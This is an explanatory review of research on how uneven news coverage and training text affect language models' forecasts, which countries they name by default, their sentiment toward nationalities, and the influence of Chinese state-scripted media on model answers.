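Nemkova's study of 22 countries measures how much news each country gets, which none of these benchmarks do, so it is the most direct comparison available between coverage and what models say. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o each had to predict, from only the country's name and the dates, whether deaths from armed conflict over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. Each model answered 30 questions per country, and the correct answer was "yes" in 132 of the 660 cases.

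Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per conflict event. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage per event, so it missed all five that occurred there. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting, and interprets the pattern as an effect of uneven training data.

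The models do seem to sort countries, but the categories may have little to do with coverage. The table shows how often each model said "yes", worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Country | Articles per conflict event | Actual escalations | Llama said yes | GPT-4o said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 0.29 | 3 of 30 | 30 | 30 |
| South Sudan | 1.02 | 9 of 30 | 30 | 24 |
| Ukraine | 4.21 | 3 of 30 | 30 | 14 |
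| Iran | 12.12 | 4 of 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Belarus | 15.34 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 63.9 | 1 of 30 | 30 | 0 |

Llama also said "yes" every time for Israel, which had the most coverage per event, and for Ukraine, which had the most articles. Its answers are consistent with expecting escalation wherever there is a war. GPT-4o's answers follow coverage more closely, but "no" was the correct answer in 115 of the 120 cases from heavily covered countries. Two of those countries, Belarus and Poland, had no escalations.

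The test's timing also limits how well it can measure knowledge. The questions cover the last 30 of 74 months, so they start around September 2023. Almeida and colleagues report that GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023. Even a model trained on everything written about South Sudan up to then could not have learned what happened there in 2025. The test therefore mostly measures a model's general impression of a country.

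Nemkova checked the quality of the conflict data by giving a simple statistical model eleven measures of recent violence but no country names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of escalations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.40 out of 1. Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o scored 0.33, which is what answering "yes" every time would score. The statistical model did about equally well at every level of coverage, which suggests that poor data from neglected countries don't explain the language models' failures. But unlike the language models, it had received recent death counts.

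In another version, the language models received the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months, and their F1 scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the information made the models worse, because a model can get a higher F1 score by predicting escalation too often, as long as it catches the real ones. In the least covered countries, the share of Llama's escalation predictions that were correct rose from 25% to 30%, but its F1 score fell because it missed more escalations. The models also still had no figures on deaths, the outcome they had to predict.

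### Predicting opinion in poorer countries

Models may also know less about what people in neglected countries think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Respondents guessed what share of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and the models had to predict those guesses. Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13.

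The models' errors were larger for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Depending on the model, income explained 11 to 27% of the variation in error, and internet access 8 to 24%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to the uneven representation of countries in training data, but they didn't measure news coverage or training text.

Their other results make it less likely that the models' larger errors in poorer countries come from knowing less about those countries. They measured the link between errors and income and internet access using prompts that already contained detailed information about each country, including how many of its people were willing to contribute themselves. When they gave the models the wrong country names but kept the other information, average errors changed by less than one point, so the models were relying mainly on the figures in the prompt.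 Those figures may be a worse guide to opinion in poorer countries, which would be a problem even for a model that knew every country equally well.

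## Which countries do models name when the question names none?

A model may answer questions about Uganda correctly and still almost never mention Uganda unless asked about it. This matters whenever someone asks for a story, a recommendation or advice without naming a country.

The standard measurement of country salience comes from Schwöbel and colleagues, who tested ten models with up to 20 billion parameters in 2023. They measured how likely each model was to complete the prompt "I live in" with each of the 127 countries for which Wikipedia listed the number of English speakers. They added up the probabilities of alternative names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom", and rescaled the results to sum to 1. Because wording affects the answer, they combined the results of 955 versions of the prompt.

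### Measuring erasure

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives country $k$, and $q_k$ that country's share of the English speakers in all 127 countries. At a threshold $r$, the set of erased countries is

$$S_r = \{k : q_k / p_k > r\}$$

and the model's total erasure is

$$\text{ER}^r = \sum_{k \in S_r} q_k \log\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right)$$

The ratio inside the logarithm makes the score sensitive to small countries, while the factor $q_k$ gives more weight to countries with many speakers. Schwöbel and colleagues set $r$ to 3 for mathematical convenience, not as a judgement about harm. It is the whole number at which the score comes closest to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. They note that a US guideline on discrimination in hiring would imply a much stricter threshold of 1.25.

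The invented example below has only four countries. Besides the share of English speakers, it gives two other baselines that a researcher might choose:

| Country | Model's probability | Share of English speakers | Share of population | Share of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rich and often in the news | 70% | 60% | 15% | 62% |
| B, populous, with few English speakers | 20% | 10% | 65% | 18% |
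| C, poor, with many English speakers | 6% | 28% | 17% | 5% |
| D, small and at war | 4% | 2% | 3% | 15% |

With English speakers as the baseline, only C counts as erased, because 28 divided by 6 is about 4.7. C adds 0.28 × log 4.7, or about 0.43, to the total. A country with the same ratio but only 1% of the speakers would add about 0.015.

Of the 127 real countries, 105 were not erased by any model. All ten models erased Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. The true list of erased countries may be longer, since figures on English speakers are missing for much of central Africa.

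### Three baselines, three verdicts

In the invented example, the same model output counts as erasing country C if the baseline is English speakers, B if it is population, and D if it is news coverage.

The argument for counting only English speakers is that the models were trained on English text. But Liu and colleagues point out that people may expect a question-answering system trained only on English to draw on knowledge written in other languages. If so, the training language is a weak reason to leave out everyone who doesn't speak English. Liu and colleagues also define a better output as one that does less to reproduce some undesirable pattern, so choosing a baseline means deciding which patterns are undesirable.

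Comparing a model's answers with each country's share of news can show whether the model exaggerates the imbalance in coverage, but not whether the result is fair to the countries concerned. A model that copied the news exactly would get a perfect score, however uneven the news was. Share of news is also a poor guide to events, as Nemkova's comparison of articles with conflict events showed.

### From mentions in training text to salience

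Schwöbel and colleagues counted how often each country appears in the Pile, the open corpus used to train several of the models they tested, to look for a cause. GPT-NeoX, the largest model, had an erasure score of 0.46 when measured against countries' English-speaking populations, and so did the Pile's country mentions. When the researchers used those mentions as the baseline instead, the model's score fell to 0.08. The model had largely reproduced the imbalance in its training text, and smaller models did much the same.

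This evidence is correlational. News probably mentions countries more often than product pages or personal blogs do, but the Pile counts don't separate news from other text.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that how often a country appears in training text affects a model's answers. The researchers trained small models from scratch and regularly asked them during training to compare two countries, for example by area. Ordinary text mentions some countries far more than others. The training corpus of OLMo 2, for example, mentions China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Early in training, the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. This tendency became much weaker when the researchers selected text that mentioned every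 country about equally often.

The models that learned the task later replaced most of these guesses with correct answers, although they remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. A prompt such as "I live in" has no right answer to learn, so the effect of frequency should last longer there. The experiment varied all mentions of a country together, so it supports the claim that training text influences the model but does not show how much of that influence comes from news.

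Schwöbel and colleagues also tried to remove the erasure by fine-tuning a small subset of GPT-2's parameters to minimise the erasure score. After five passes through the training prompts, little erasure remained, even for prompts with pronouns the model had not seen in this training. Erasure fell less for prompts with new verbs, such as "reside" instead of "live". The fine-tuning also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 5%.

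This training is an easy fix for a narrow problem. All the prompts concerned someone's home country, so the result doesn't show that the model would mention Nigeria more often in a story. The training also doesn't add any facts about Nigeria.

### Do models exaggerate the imbalance in the news?

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) did compare models with news in an earlier study, *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*. They used news sentences about various countries to find the units in each model that responded most to each country. They then had GPT-2 and BLOOM-560m, a small multilingual model, write text with one country's units switched on and another country's name in the prompt. They did this for every combination of 67 countries and linked the people, places and organisations in the text to countries.

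About 11.5% of these names belonged to the United States, although the text mentioned 246 countries and territories. In every language tested, the ten most prominent countries took a larger share of the generated text than of the news sentences. Faisal and Anastasopoulos conclude that the models amplify favouritism towards powerful countries.

The comparison is weak because the study's news sample had about 100 sentences for each country, however often newspapers cover it. In Grasland's count of real newspapers, the United States got 15% of foreign stories, more than its share of the generated text. But the prompts also gave all 67 countries equal weight, which probably lowered the American share of that text. The study shows that powerful countries appeared more often in the models' text about other countries than in a balanced sample of news, but not whether the models were more lopsided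 than the news people actually read.

### Tracing answers to documents

Overall counts of mentions can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced answers from OLMo-7B to documents in its training corpus, Dolma. They told the model that "my neighbor" belonged to one of 110 cultures and had it complete a sentence about what the neighbour was eating or wearing, 300 times per culture for each topic. The results show which other cultures' foods and clothes the model mentions even when the prompt names a culture, so they measure salience only indirectly.

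For each food or garment, the researchers worked as follows:

1. They found the documents that mention both the item and the culture.
2. They kept a document if the two appeared within 2,048 tokens of each other and it mentioned that culture at least as often as all others combined. They also accepted somewhat less focused documents if the two were within two sentences of each other.
3. They divided the number of documents kept by the number of all documents that mention the item.
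4. They counted the item as memorised for a culture if this score was far higher than for most other cultures that the model had linked with the item.

The model had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Generic items such as chicken or jeans, which the model gave for at least half the cultures, made up 79% of food answers and 91% of clothing answers.

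The model also used items from one culture in answers about others. For example, it described South Koreans as wearing kimonos, which it had memorised as Japanese. This happened more often with items from cultures that had more documents about their food (a correlation of 0.72) or clothing (0.76).

Some of this apparent borrowing is legitimate. The method treats biryani as an Indian dish that the model transferred to Pakistan, but people in both countries eat it. The method counts an item as memorised only if it stands out for a given culture, so it can misclassify items that several cultures share.

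The role of news also seems to depend on the subject. The documents that connected biryani with India and Pakistan were mostly about recipes and restaurants, while those that connected the hijab with Iran and Saudi Arabia were about politics, government and women's rights. News and commentary may well have contributed more to the hijab documents, but Li and colleagues did not measure the share of news in either group.

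### Which country recent chatbots assume

Users notice salience most when a chatbot assumes the wrong country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI-generated advice that applied US tax rules to Canadians. To test such assumptions, they gave seven models 60 short phrases about public rules, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and recorded whose rules each answer described. The table shows the results for English prompts:

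| Instruction | Models from | US rules | China's rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | United States | 29% | 0% | 1% | 70% |
| None | China | 16% | 8% | 2% | 74% |
| Give only one answer | United States | 70% | 1% | 21% | 8% |
| Give only one answer | China | 81% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Unless told to give a single answer, the models mostly compared several countries or stayed general. When they were told to, 74.5% of all answers to English prompts used US rules, far more than the American share of the world's English speakers. With the same instruction in Chinese, 53.3% used China's rules. Real users often give some clue to where they are, so they may get the wrong country's rules less often than these prompts suggest.

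Models also default to the US in languages other than English. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 questions to 32 models. The answers depend on the country, as with the emergency phone number. In 11 of these languages, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses. Since countries often share an answer, the answer for a randomly chosen country where people speak the language would match the US one 26% of the time.

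That comparison overstates how often models assume the user is American. A response that lists several answers counts if the US one is among them, whereas the 26% figure allows only one answer per question. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which post-training makes more common. It replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5%. For example, one model was asked in French when the constitution was signed and gave the date of the US Constitution.

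Among countries that share a language, the models favoured those with more people. In Spanish, for example, they gave answers for Mexico and Spain more often than for Honduras and Bolivia. Mexico is over-represented against the baseline Mor-Lan and colleagues use, which weights all countries about equally. Measured by population, it would almost certainly be under-represented, because a country with ten times the population scored only 0.19 higher, on a scale where 1 is the expected share.

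In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for advice on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. When the prompt named no country, the advice matched documented customs 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut the gap to 7 to 9 points, so the models had learned many customs that they didn't apply by default. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, which suggests that their default was already close to the United States.

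The customs came from an Australian guide to other cultures, and the guide may focus on customs that Australians find unfamiliar. That would make the gap between English-speaking and other countries look larger than it is.

Requests for ideas show a similar pattern. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o about food, festivals and other subjects without naming a country. The United States came up far more than any of the other 28 countries they looked for. In a test of travel recommendations, *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) found that eight of the world's sub-regions never came up and eight more rarely did, including all of those in Africa. However, tourists don't visit all regions equally, so travel recommendations could also be compared with where tourists actually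 go.

These prompts came from researchers, but the default also appears in answers to real users' questions. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found that an unprompted US perspective was among the four most common failings in three recent models' answers. However, another model judged the answers, and some of the users may have been Americans who wanted a US perspective.

None of these chatbot tests measured how much news about each country the models had trained on. Wang and Suresh say their results could come from pretraining text, post-training, differences in translation, or hidden instructions from the companies that run the models.

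Models don't always default to the United States. In *StereoTales* (2026), researchers had 23 models invent characters and recorded where the characters came from. With English prompts, 37.4% were from Latin America, 33.3% from North America and 3.4% from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers suggest that post-training may have increased the representation of Americans of Latin American origin. If they are right, the most common origin in these stories reflects developers' choices more than the volume of news.

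## Does the tone of coverage become the model's attitude to a country?

A model can mention a country often and still describe it negatively. Agenda-setting research on readers would suggest that negative coverage makes a model describe a country less favorably. Testing this requires measuring both the tone of the training text and how favorably the trained model describes the country, but most studies measure only the model.

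In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (2023), Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues measured both the tone of coverage of countries and the model's attitude to them for BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They called their method LABDet.

### Measuring the text and the model

They first collected every sentence in BERT's training data that contained one of 30 names, mostly nationalities but also broader labels such as "African" and "Arab". They blanked out the name and had another model, RoBERTa, rate how positive the rest of the sentence was. The average rating ranged from 0.55 for sentences about Syrians to 0.72 for those about Americans, Brazilians and Filipinos.

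They then scored BERT itself in three steps:

1. They trained a small classifier to tell from BERT's internal state whether a sentence was positive or negative. The training sentences, such as "This day is making me feel happy", mentioned no nationality, and BERT itself stayed unchanged.
2. They gave BERT neutral sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral", and the same sentences with a blank in place of the nationality.
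3. They subtracted the score for the blank version from the score for the version with the nationality.

A negative result means that the nationality alone made a neutral sentence look worse. The table shows some of the results:

| Name | Positivity of the text | Sentences in the text | BERT's sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian | 0.55 | 43,000 | −0.20 |
| Turk | 0.57 | 7,000 | −0.48 |
| Afghan | 0.60 | 24,000 | +0.06 |
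| German | 0.63 | 593,000 | −0.21 |
| Nigerian | 0.68 | 25,000 | +0.24 |
| Brazilian | 0.72 | 76,000 | +0.40 |
| American | 0.72 | 1,554,000 | +0.08 |

Across all 30 names, the positivity of the text correlated with BERT's sentiment at 0.59. In the published figures, the correlation is still about 0.54 when the Turks are excluded, so one extreme case doesn't explain it.

In the same figures, the correlation between BERT's sentiment toward a nationality and the logarithm of the number of sentences mentioning it is only about 0.06. So BERT was no more favourable to the nationalities that its training text mentioned most. At least in this model, sentiment seems to follow the tone of the text rather than its volume.

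However, BERT's developers trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, not news, and over 90% of the sentences with these names came from Wikipedia. Some of Wikipedia's tone comes from news, but much comes from history. Köksal and colleagues suggest that the low positivity for Germans and Japanese reflects the Second World War, and that the low positivity for Vietnamese reflects the Vietnam War. Today's newspapers might describe all three quite differently.

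Köksal and colleagues say their result strongly suggests that the training data caused the bias. That claim is too strong for a correlation, partly because of how they scored the text. Blanking out "Syrian" doesn't hide the country if the sentence also mentions Damascus, and place names can affect a model's sentiment ratings. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) found that changing the country named in a sentence could change a classifier's predictions of negative emotions such as anger by up to 60%. RoBERTa's training text overlapped with BERT's, so the two models may share some biases, which would produce a correlation even if the sentences were equally positive.

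Researchers could now repeat the study with news, because open corpora let them score news documents separately. *How far can bias go?* (2024) uses a similar design for gender, comparing associations in the Dolma corpus with those in the outputs of OLMo 7B before and after post-training.

### Training models on chosen news

A stronger test is to train copies of one model, each on different news, and see whether their answers differ. Two teams have done this, though neither asked about countries.

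In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained each of several copies of BERT on one week of coronavirus articles from a single outlet (CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* or the radio network NPR), 384 articles on average. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a blank, such as one that could be filled with "major" or "minor" to describe the outbreak's threat to the health of the US population. They measured how much the news training had raised or lowered the probability of each answer, and compared the results with the survey answers of Americans who named that outlet as their main source of news.

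The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. The Fox copy gave more weight to "minor" than the CNN copy did, and Fox's articles contained more sentences that played down the threat. In a second test, on confidence in the economy, the correlation was only 0.10 overall, but 0.38 for questions about how the country had done recently. Those questions are the closest to judgements of a foreign country, because people can't answer them from their own lives alone.

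The training part of this study is experimental, because only the added news differed between the copies. The comparison with survey answers is correlational, and Chu and colleagues say they did not measure causality. A model could also get a fairly good correlation just by predicting the answers that are popular with everyone, as BERT's score without news training suggests.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested political attitudes more directly. They further pretrained RoBERTa and GPT-2 on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. They then tested the models with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores social and economic values separately, each from −10 to 10.

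Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The average changes in RoBERTa were mostly small:

| Added text | Change in social score | Change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

News moved the economic score more, while Reddit moved the social score more. Feng and colleagues speculate that this is because news often reports on economic issues, while political discussion on social media tends to focus on social ones. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the models to the extremes. They suggest that it is hard to change what a model learned in pretraining. If so, these experiments may understate the effect of news included in the training text from the start.

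The added news also affected how the RoBERTa copies judged misinformation. Feng and colleagues trained each copy to detect it, using the same examples. Copies given left-leaning or right-leaning text were stricter with false claims from media of the opposite leaning than with those from media that shared their leaning. A model trained mostly on one country's newspapers might likewise judge that country's claims less strictly than a rival's.

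Both studies show that a model can pick up an outlet's slant from its ordinary articles. But American party politics is unusually easy to test, because the two sides disagree openly and repeatedly. The slant in foreign news may come more from which events editors choose to report. The experiments closest to testing attitudes to countries used propaganda. In one, cited by Li and colleagues, further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

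### What audits of finished models find

Far more studies test models whose training text the researchers never examined. One of these, *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Narayanan Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), included a sample of news for comparison. The researchers had GPT-2 continue prompts such as "The French people are", generating 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities. They scored the stories with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 using a list of positive and negative words. They also scored 50 English-language news articles from or about each country.

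| Country | GPT-2's stories | News and magazine articles |
|---|---|---|
| France | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| United Kingdom | +0.29 | +0.10 |
| Libya | −0.70 | +0.08 |
| Sierra Leone | −0.70 | +0.23 |
| South Sudan | −0.73 | +0.17 |

The two columns would match if GPT-2 had copied the tone of these articles. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that the model exaggerates negative views of some countries. But the articles include some from each country's own press, which also covers sport, business and local life, while GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, which probably contained more foreign reports about wars and disasters. The researchers also chose countries for their extreme GPT-2 scores, and countries selected that way will usually look less extreme on any second measure.

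The study reports correlations of 0.82 between the stories' sentiment and a country's number of internet users, and 0.94 between sentiment and its income level. Both are much weaker evidence than they seem. Correlating only the averages for the four income groups also gives 0.94, so that figure appears to be based on four data points rather than 193 countries. The averages also conflict with the scores for individual countries. The group with the most internet users averages 0.495, which is higher than the highest score for any single country (France, at 0.375).

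*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on a range of topics. Some topics, such as population density, had a right answer, but others, such as the average morality or intelligence of residents, did not. For topics without a right answer, the researchers thought an unbiased model should give every place the same rating, answer at random or refuse.

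Instead, the models tended to give higher ratings to places with higher infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for prosperity. For ratings of intelligence, the rank correlation with infant survival was 0.67 for Gemini Pro and 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo looked less biased partly because it often gave different places the same rating. When the researchers averaged its possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.59.

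A correlation doesn't show how large the differences are, so Manvi and colleagues defined a bias score:

$$B = \rho \cdot \text{MAD} \cdot a^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and $a$ is the share of questions the model answers. The average score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2 70B. Because the formula squares the answer rate, a model that answers half the questions gets a quarter of the score it would get if it answered all of them with the same pattern of ratings. A low score can therefore mean that a model has no preference or that it often doesn't answer.

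In *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham used forced choices instead. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. A typical question asked which of two countries had smarter people, and the instructions required the model to pick one. Comparing 197 countries on each topic took 38,612 questions, because every pair was presented in both orders. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and otherwise scored zero.

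In the ranking of where people are smarter, all high-income countries were near the top and most African countries near the bottom, with Chad last. Rankings on other topics were less predictable. Brazil and Nigeria ranked high for music. Iran came first for poetry, but BERT's sentiment score for "Iranian" was −0.24. A single score for tone or attitude would not show that a country can have a good reputation in one respect and a bad one in another.

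The rankings also can't show how strong a preference is. Kerche and colleagues set the model to answer with almost no random variation, so a model that slightly prefers Germany to Brazil would choose Germany nearly every time, as would one with a strong preference. In about 16% of the country comparisons, the model gave inconsistent answers or refused. This happened most often with insulting questions, such as where people are uglier or lazier.

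### Bad news and unfair generalisations

An audit can count a negative answer as bias even when the answer is true. "Which country is safer?" is partly a question about crime and war, but "Which country has smarter people?" asks for a generalisation about everyone who lives there. The two need different standards:

| What a model might write | What it is | When it would be biased |
|---|---|---|
| "South Sudan has had a civil war." | An accurate negative fact | If the model brings it up in unrelated answers, or leaves out similar facts about other countries |
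| "South Sudan is less safe than Finland." | A comparison that data can support | If the model exaggerates the difference |
| "South Sudanese people are violent." | A generalisation about a people | Always |

VADER scores words, so it can't reliably distinguish these sentences. It would count an accurate story about famine in South Sudan against the model in much the same way as an insult. LABDet handles this better because "This Syrian person is neutral" gives no reason to judge the person by a war. A model that can describe the war accurately but treats that sentence like the same sentence about any other nationality would have learned about the war without becoming prejudiced against Syrians.

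Models' judgements of governments are harder to interpret because countries do behave differently. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) gave models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with two rival national accounts. The models could choose either account, call both equally correct or reject both. On disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American account 71% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called the two equally correct.

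These results may reflect bias, but one account may also fit the evidence better, and the study has no independent measure of which was more accurate. One side's account may also be better written, since the researchers prepared the accounts themselves, partly with other language models. To check whether the models were just reacting to country names, the researchers attached each name to the other side's account. GPT-4o-mini then rejected both accounts 43% of the time, compared with 7% when the names were correct, so its answers depended at least partly on what the accounts said.

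Choi and colleagues compare models' judgements with votes in the UN Security Council. In their direct test, all four models made China look more uncooperative than its votes implied on six of the Council's eight functions. This gap is better evidence of bias than a low rating alone, but it depends on their decision to count abstentions as neutral.

Choi and colleagues' test with imaginary vetoes is less convincing. Mistral's model blamed Russia about 89% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini blamed the United States 60% of the time and Russia 37%. The study counts all such answers as bias. But Russia and the United States have the two least cooperative voting records on most functions in the study's baseline, so a well-informed person told about a veto might have made the same guesses.

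Expert ratings can serve as a baseline where no voting record exists. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compares models' ratings of countries on 54 aspects of democracy with those of V-Dem, a research project that collects expert assessments. For a typical country, the correlation with the experts was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama 3.1. Against this baseline, a low rating for a dictatorship isn't bias unless it is lower than the experts' rating. A correlation alone can't show whether it is lower, because a model could rank everything in the same order as the experts and still rate it all too harshly. The experts may also have formed some of their views from the same news that the models trained on.

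### Other explanations, including wealth

An audit of a finished model can't identify where a preference came from. The University of Oxford's announcement of the GPT-4o-mini audit, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), describes the answers as mirroring biases in the data that models ingest. But Kerche and colleagues didn't measure that data, and they acknowledge that their explanation is interpretive. Post-training could also be responsible. Bladon and Bent found that the gaps between countries in models' preferences widened during post-training in six of the seven model families they tested.

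A country's wealth is another possible explanation. Rich countries get more news coverage, and they also have better hospitals, more famous universities and more people writing about themselves online. A model could learn to favour them from any of this. In the ratings by Manvi and colleagues, for example, a model might have wrongly used infant mortality as a sign of how intelligent a place's residents are. This could happen even if its training data contained no hostile news stories.

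Researchers can partly check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related among countries with the same level of a third. If $x$ is favourable coverage, $y$ is the model's attitude and $z$ is wealth, the formula is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage and attitude have a correlation of 0.6, and that wealth has a correlation of 0.7 with each. Then

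$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.49)}} = \frac{0.11}{0.51} \approx 0.22$$

Wealth would account for most of the apparent link between coverage and attitude. With only 30 countries, a partial correlation of 0.22 could easily arise by chance. If wealth had a correlation of about 0.77 with both coverage and attitude, it would account for the whole link. Income is also an imperfect measure of a country's prosperity and prominence, so part of the remaining 0.22 could be due to wealth too.

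Wealth is a less likely explanation for the LABDet results, because BERT's sentiment was negative for Germans and Japanese but positive for Indians, Nigerians and Filipinos. Köksal and colleagues suggest that a nationality gets more favourable text when many people of that nationality write in English. India, for instance, had about 4,000 active editors on English Wikipedia, the third most after the United States and the United Kingdom.

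Köksal and colleagues also tested models that other developers had trained on a single language. Turks had the lowest score of the 30 names in the English model but one of the highest in the German model, perhaps because Germany's large and long-established Turkish population writes in German. In the Turkish model, Armenians scored lowest and Koreans highest. The researchers didn't measure the tone of the German or Turkish training text, and they looked for historical explanations only after seeing the scores. But Turkey's wealth is the same whatever language a model is trained on, so wealth alone can't explain why Turks scored so differently in the English and German models.

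## What happens when a state controls the news, or the question is asked in another language?

The experiments with American news outlets showed that a model can pick up an outlet's slant, but they tested views on a pandemic and on American politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published online in *Nature* in May, examines how news affects what models say about a country. The researchers chose China because its government scripts some of the news, so they could identify that text and look for its effects. Their six studies range from training text to chatbots' answers, and only one changes what a model is trained on.

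Waight and colleagues started from two collections of articles, which they call "state-coordinated media". The first holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that followed a script from the central government. Several of the researchers had identified these articles in earlier work. Both commercial and party newspapers printed the scripts. The second collection holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

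### State text in the training data

In Study 1, the researchers searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages that share wording with these articles. They compared five-word sequences and scored each pair of texts from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

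Of about 189 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched. The rate was similar for pages that mention football or the weather. For pages that mention political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The overall figure therefore understates how much state wording there is in the Chinese political text that models train on.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. But that comparison leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites, while the state matches include copies on any site. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

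Only 12% of the matched pages came from a known government or news site, and most shared passages with a state article instead of reprinting it in full. Official wording seems to have spread widely across the Chinese internet. The match rate measures only shared wording, so it would also count a page that quoted a slogan to criticise it.

Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so in study 2 the researchers looked for traces of it. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase and checked how closely each continuation resembled the real second half.

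The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the web phrases. The web phrases included some of the most repeated sentences on the Chinese web, such as the notice that a site doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the web phrases, so guesswork probably doesn't explain why the models reproduced party slogans this often, even though official language is formulaic.

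### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

Study 3 tested what such text does to a model. Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and made three versions with different added text. They then trained every version to follow the same English instructions and asked it 144 questions, in Chinese, about China's leaders, institutions and political system. The table shows how the versions answered one of them:

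| Added text | Matched to the scripted news by | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| Scripted news | | No, it is a democracy |
| Other state-controlled news | Topic, year and length | No, its system is a hybrid |
| General Chinese web pages | Length | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it |

GPT-4o compared each answer from the trained model with the answer from the version without added text and picked the one more favourable to China. When the model had trained on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o picked its answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so this training used no more than about 3.3 million tokens.

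The 80% is the share of comparisons the trained version won, and 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't measure how much the answers changed. A tiny shift in every answer could produce 100%, while a drastic change in a fifth of the answers and none in the rest would produce only 60%. When GPT-4o rated the answers one at a time, scripted news still raised the share of positive answers more than the other texts did.

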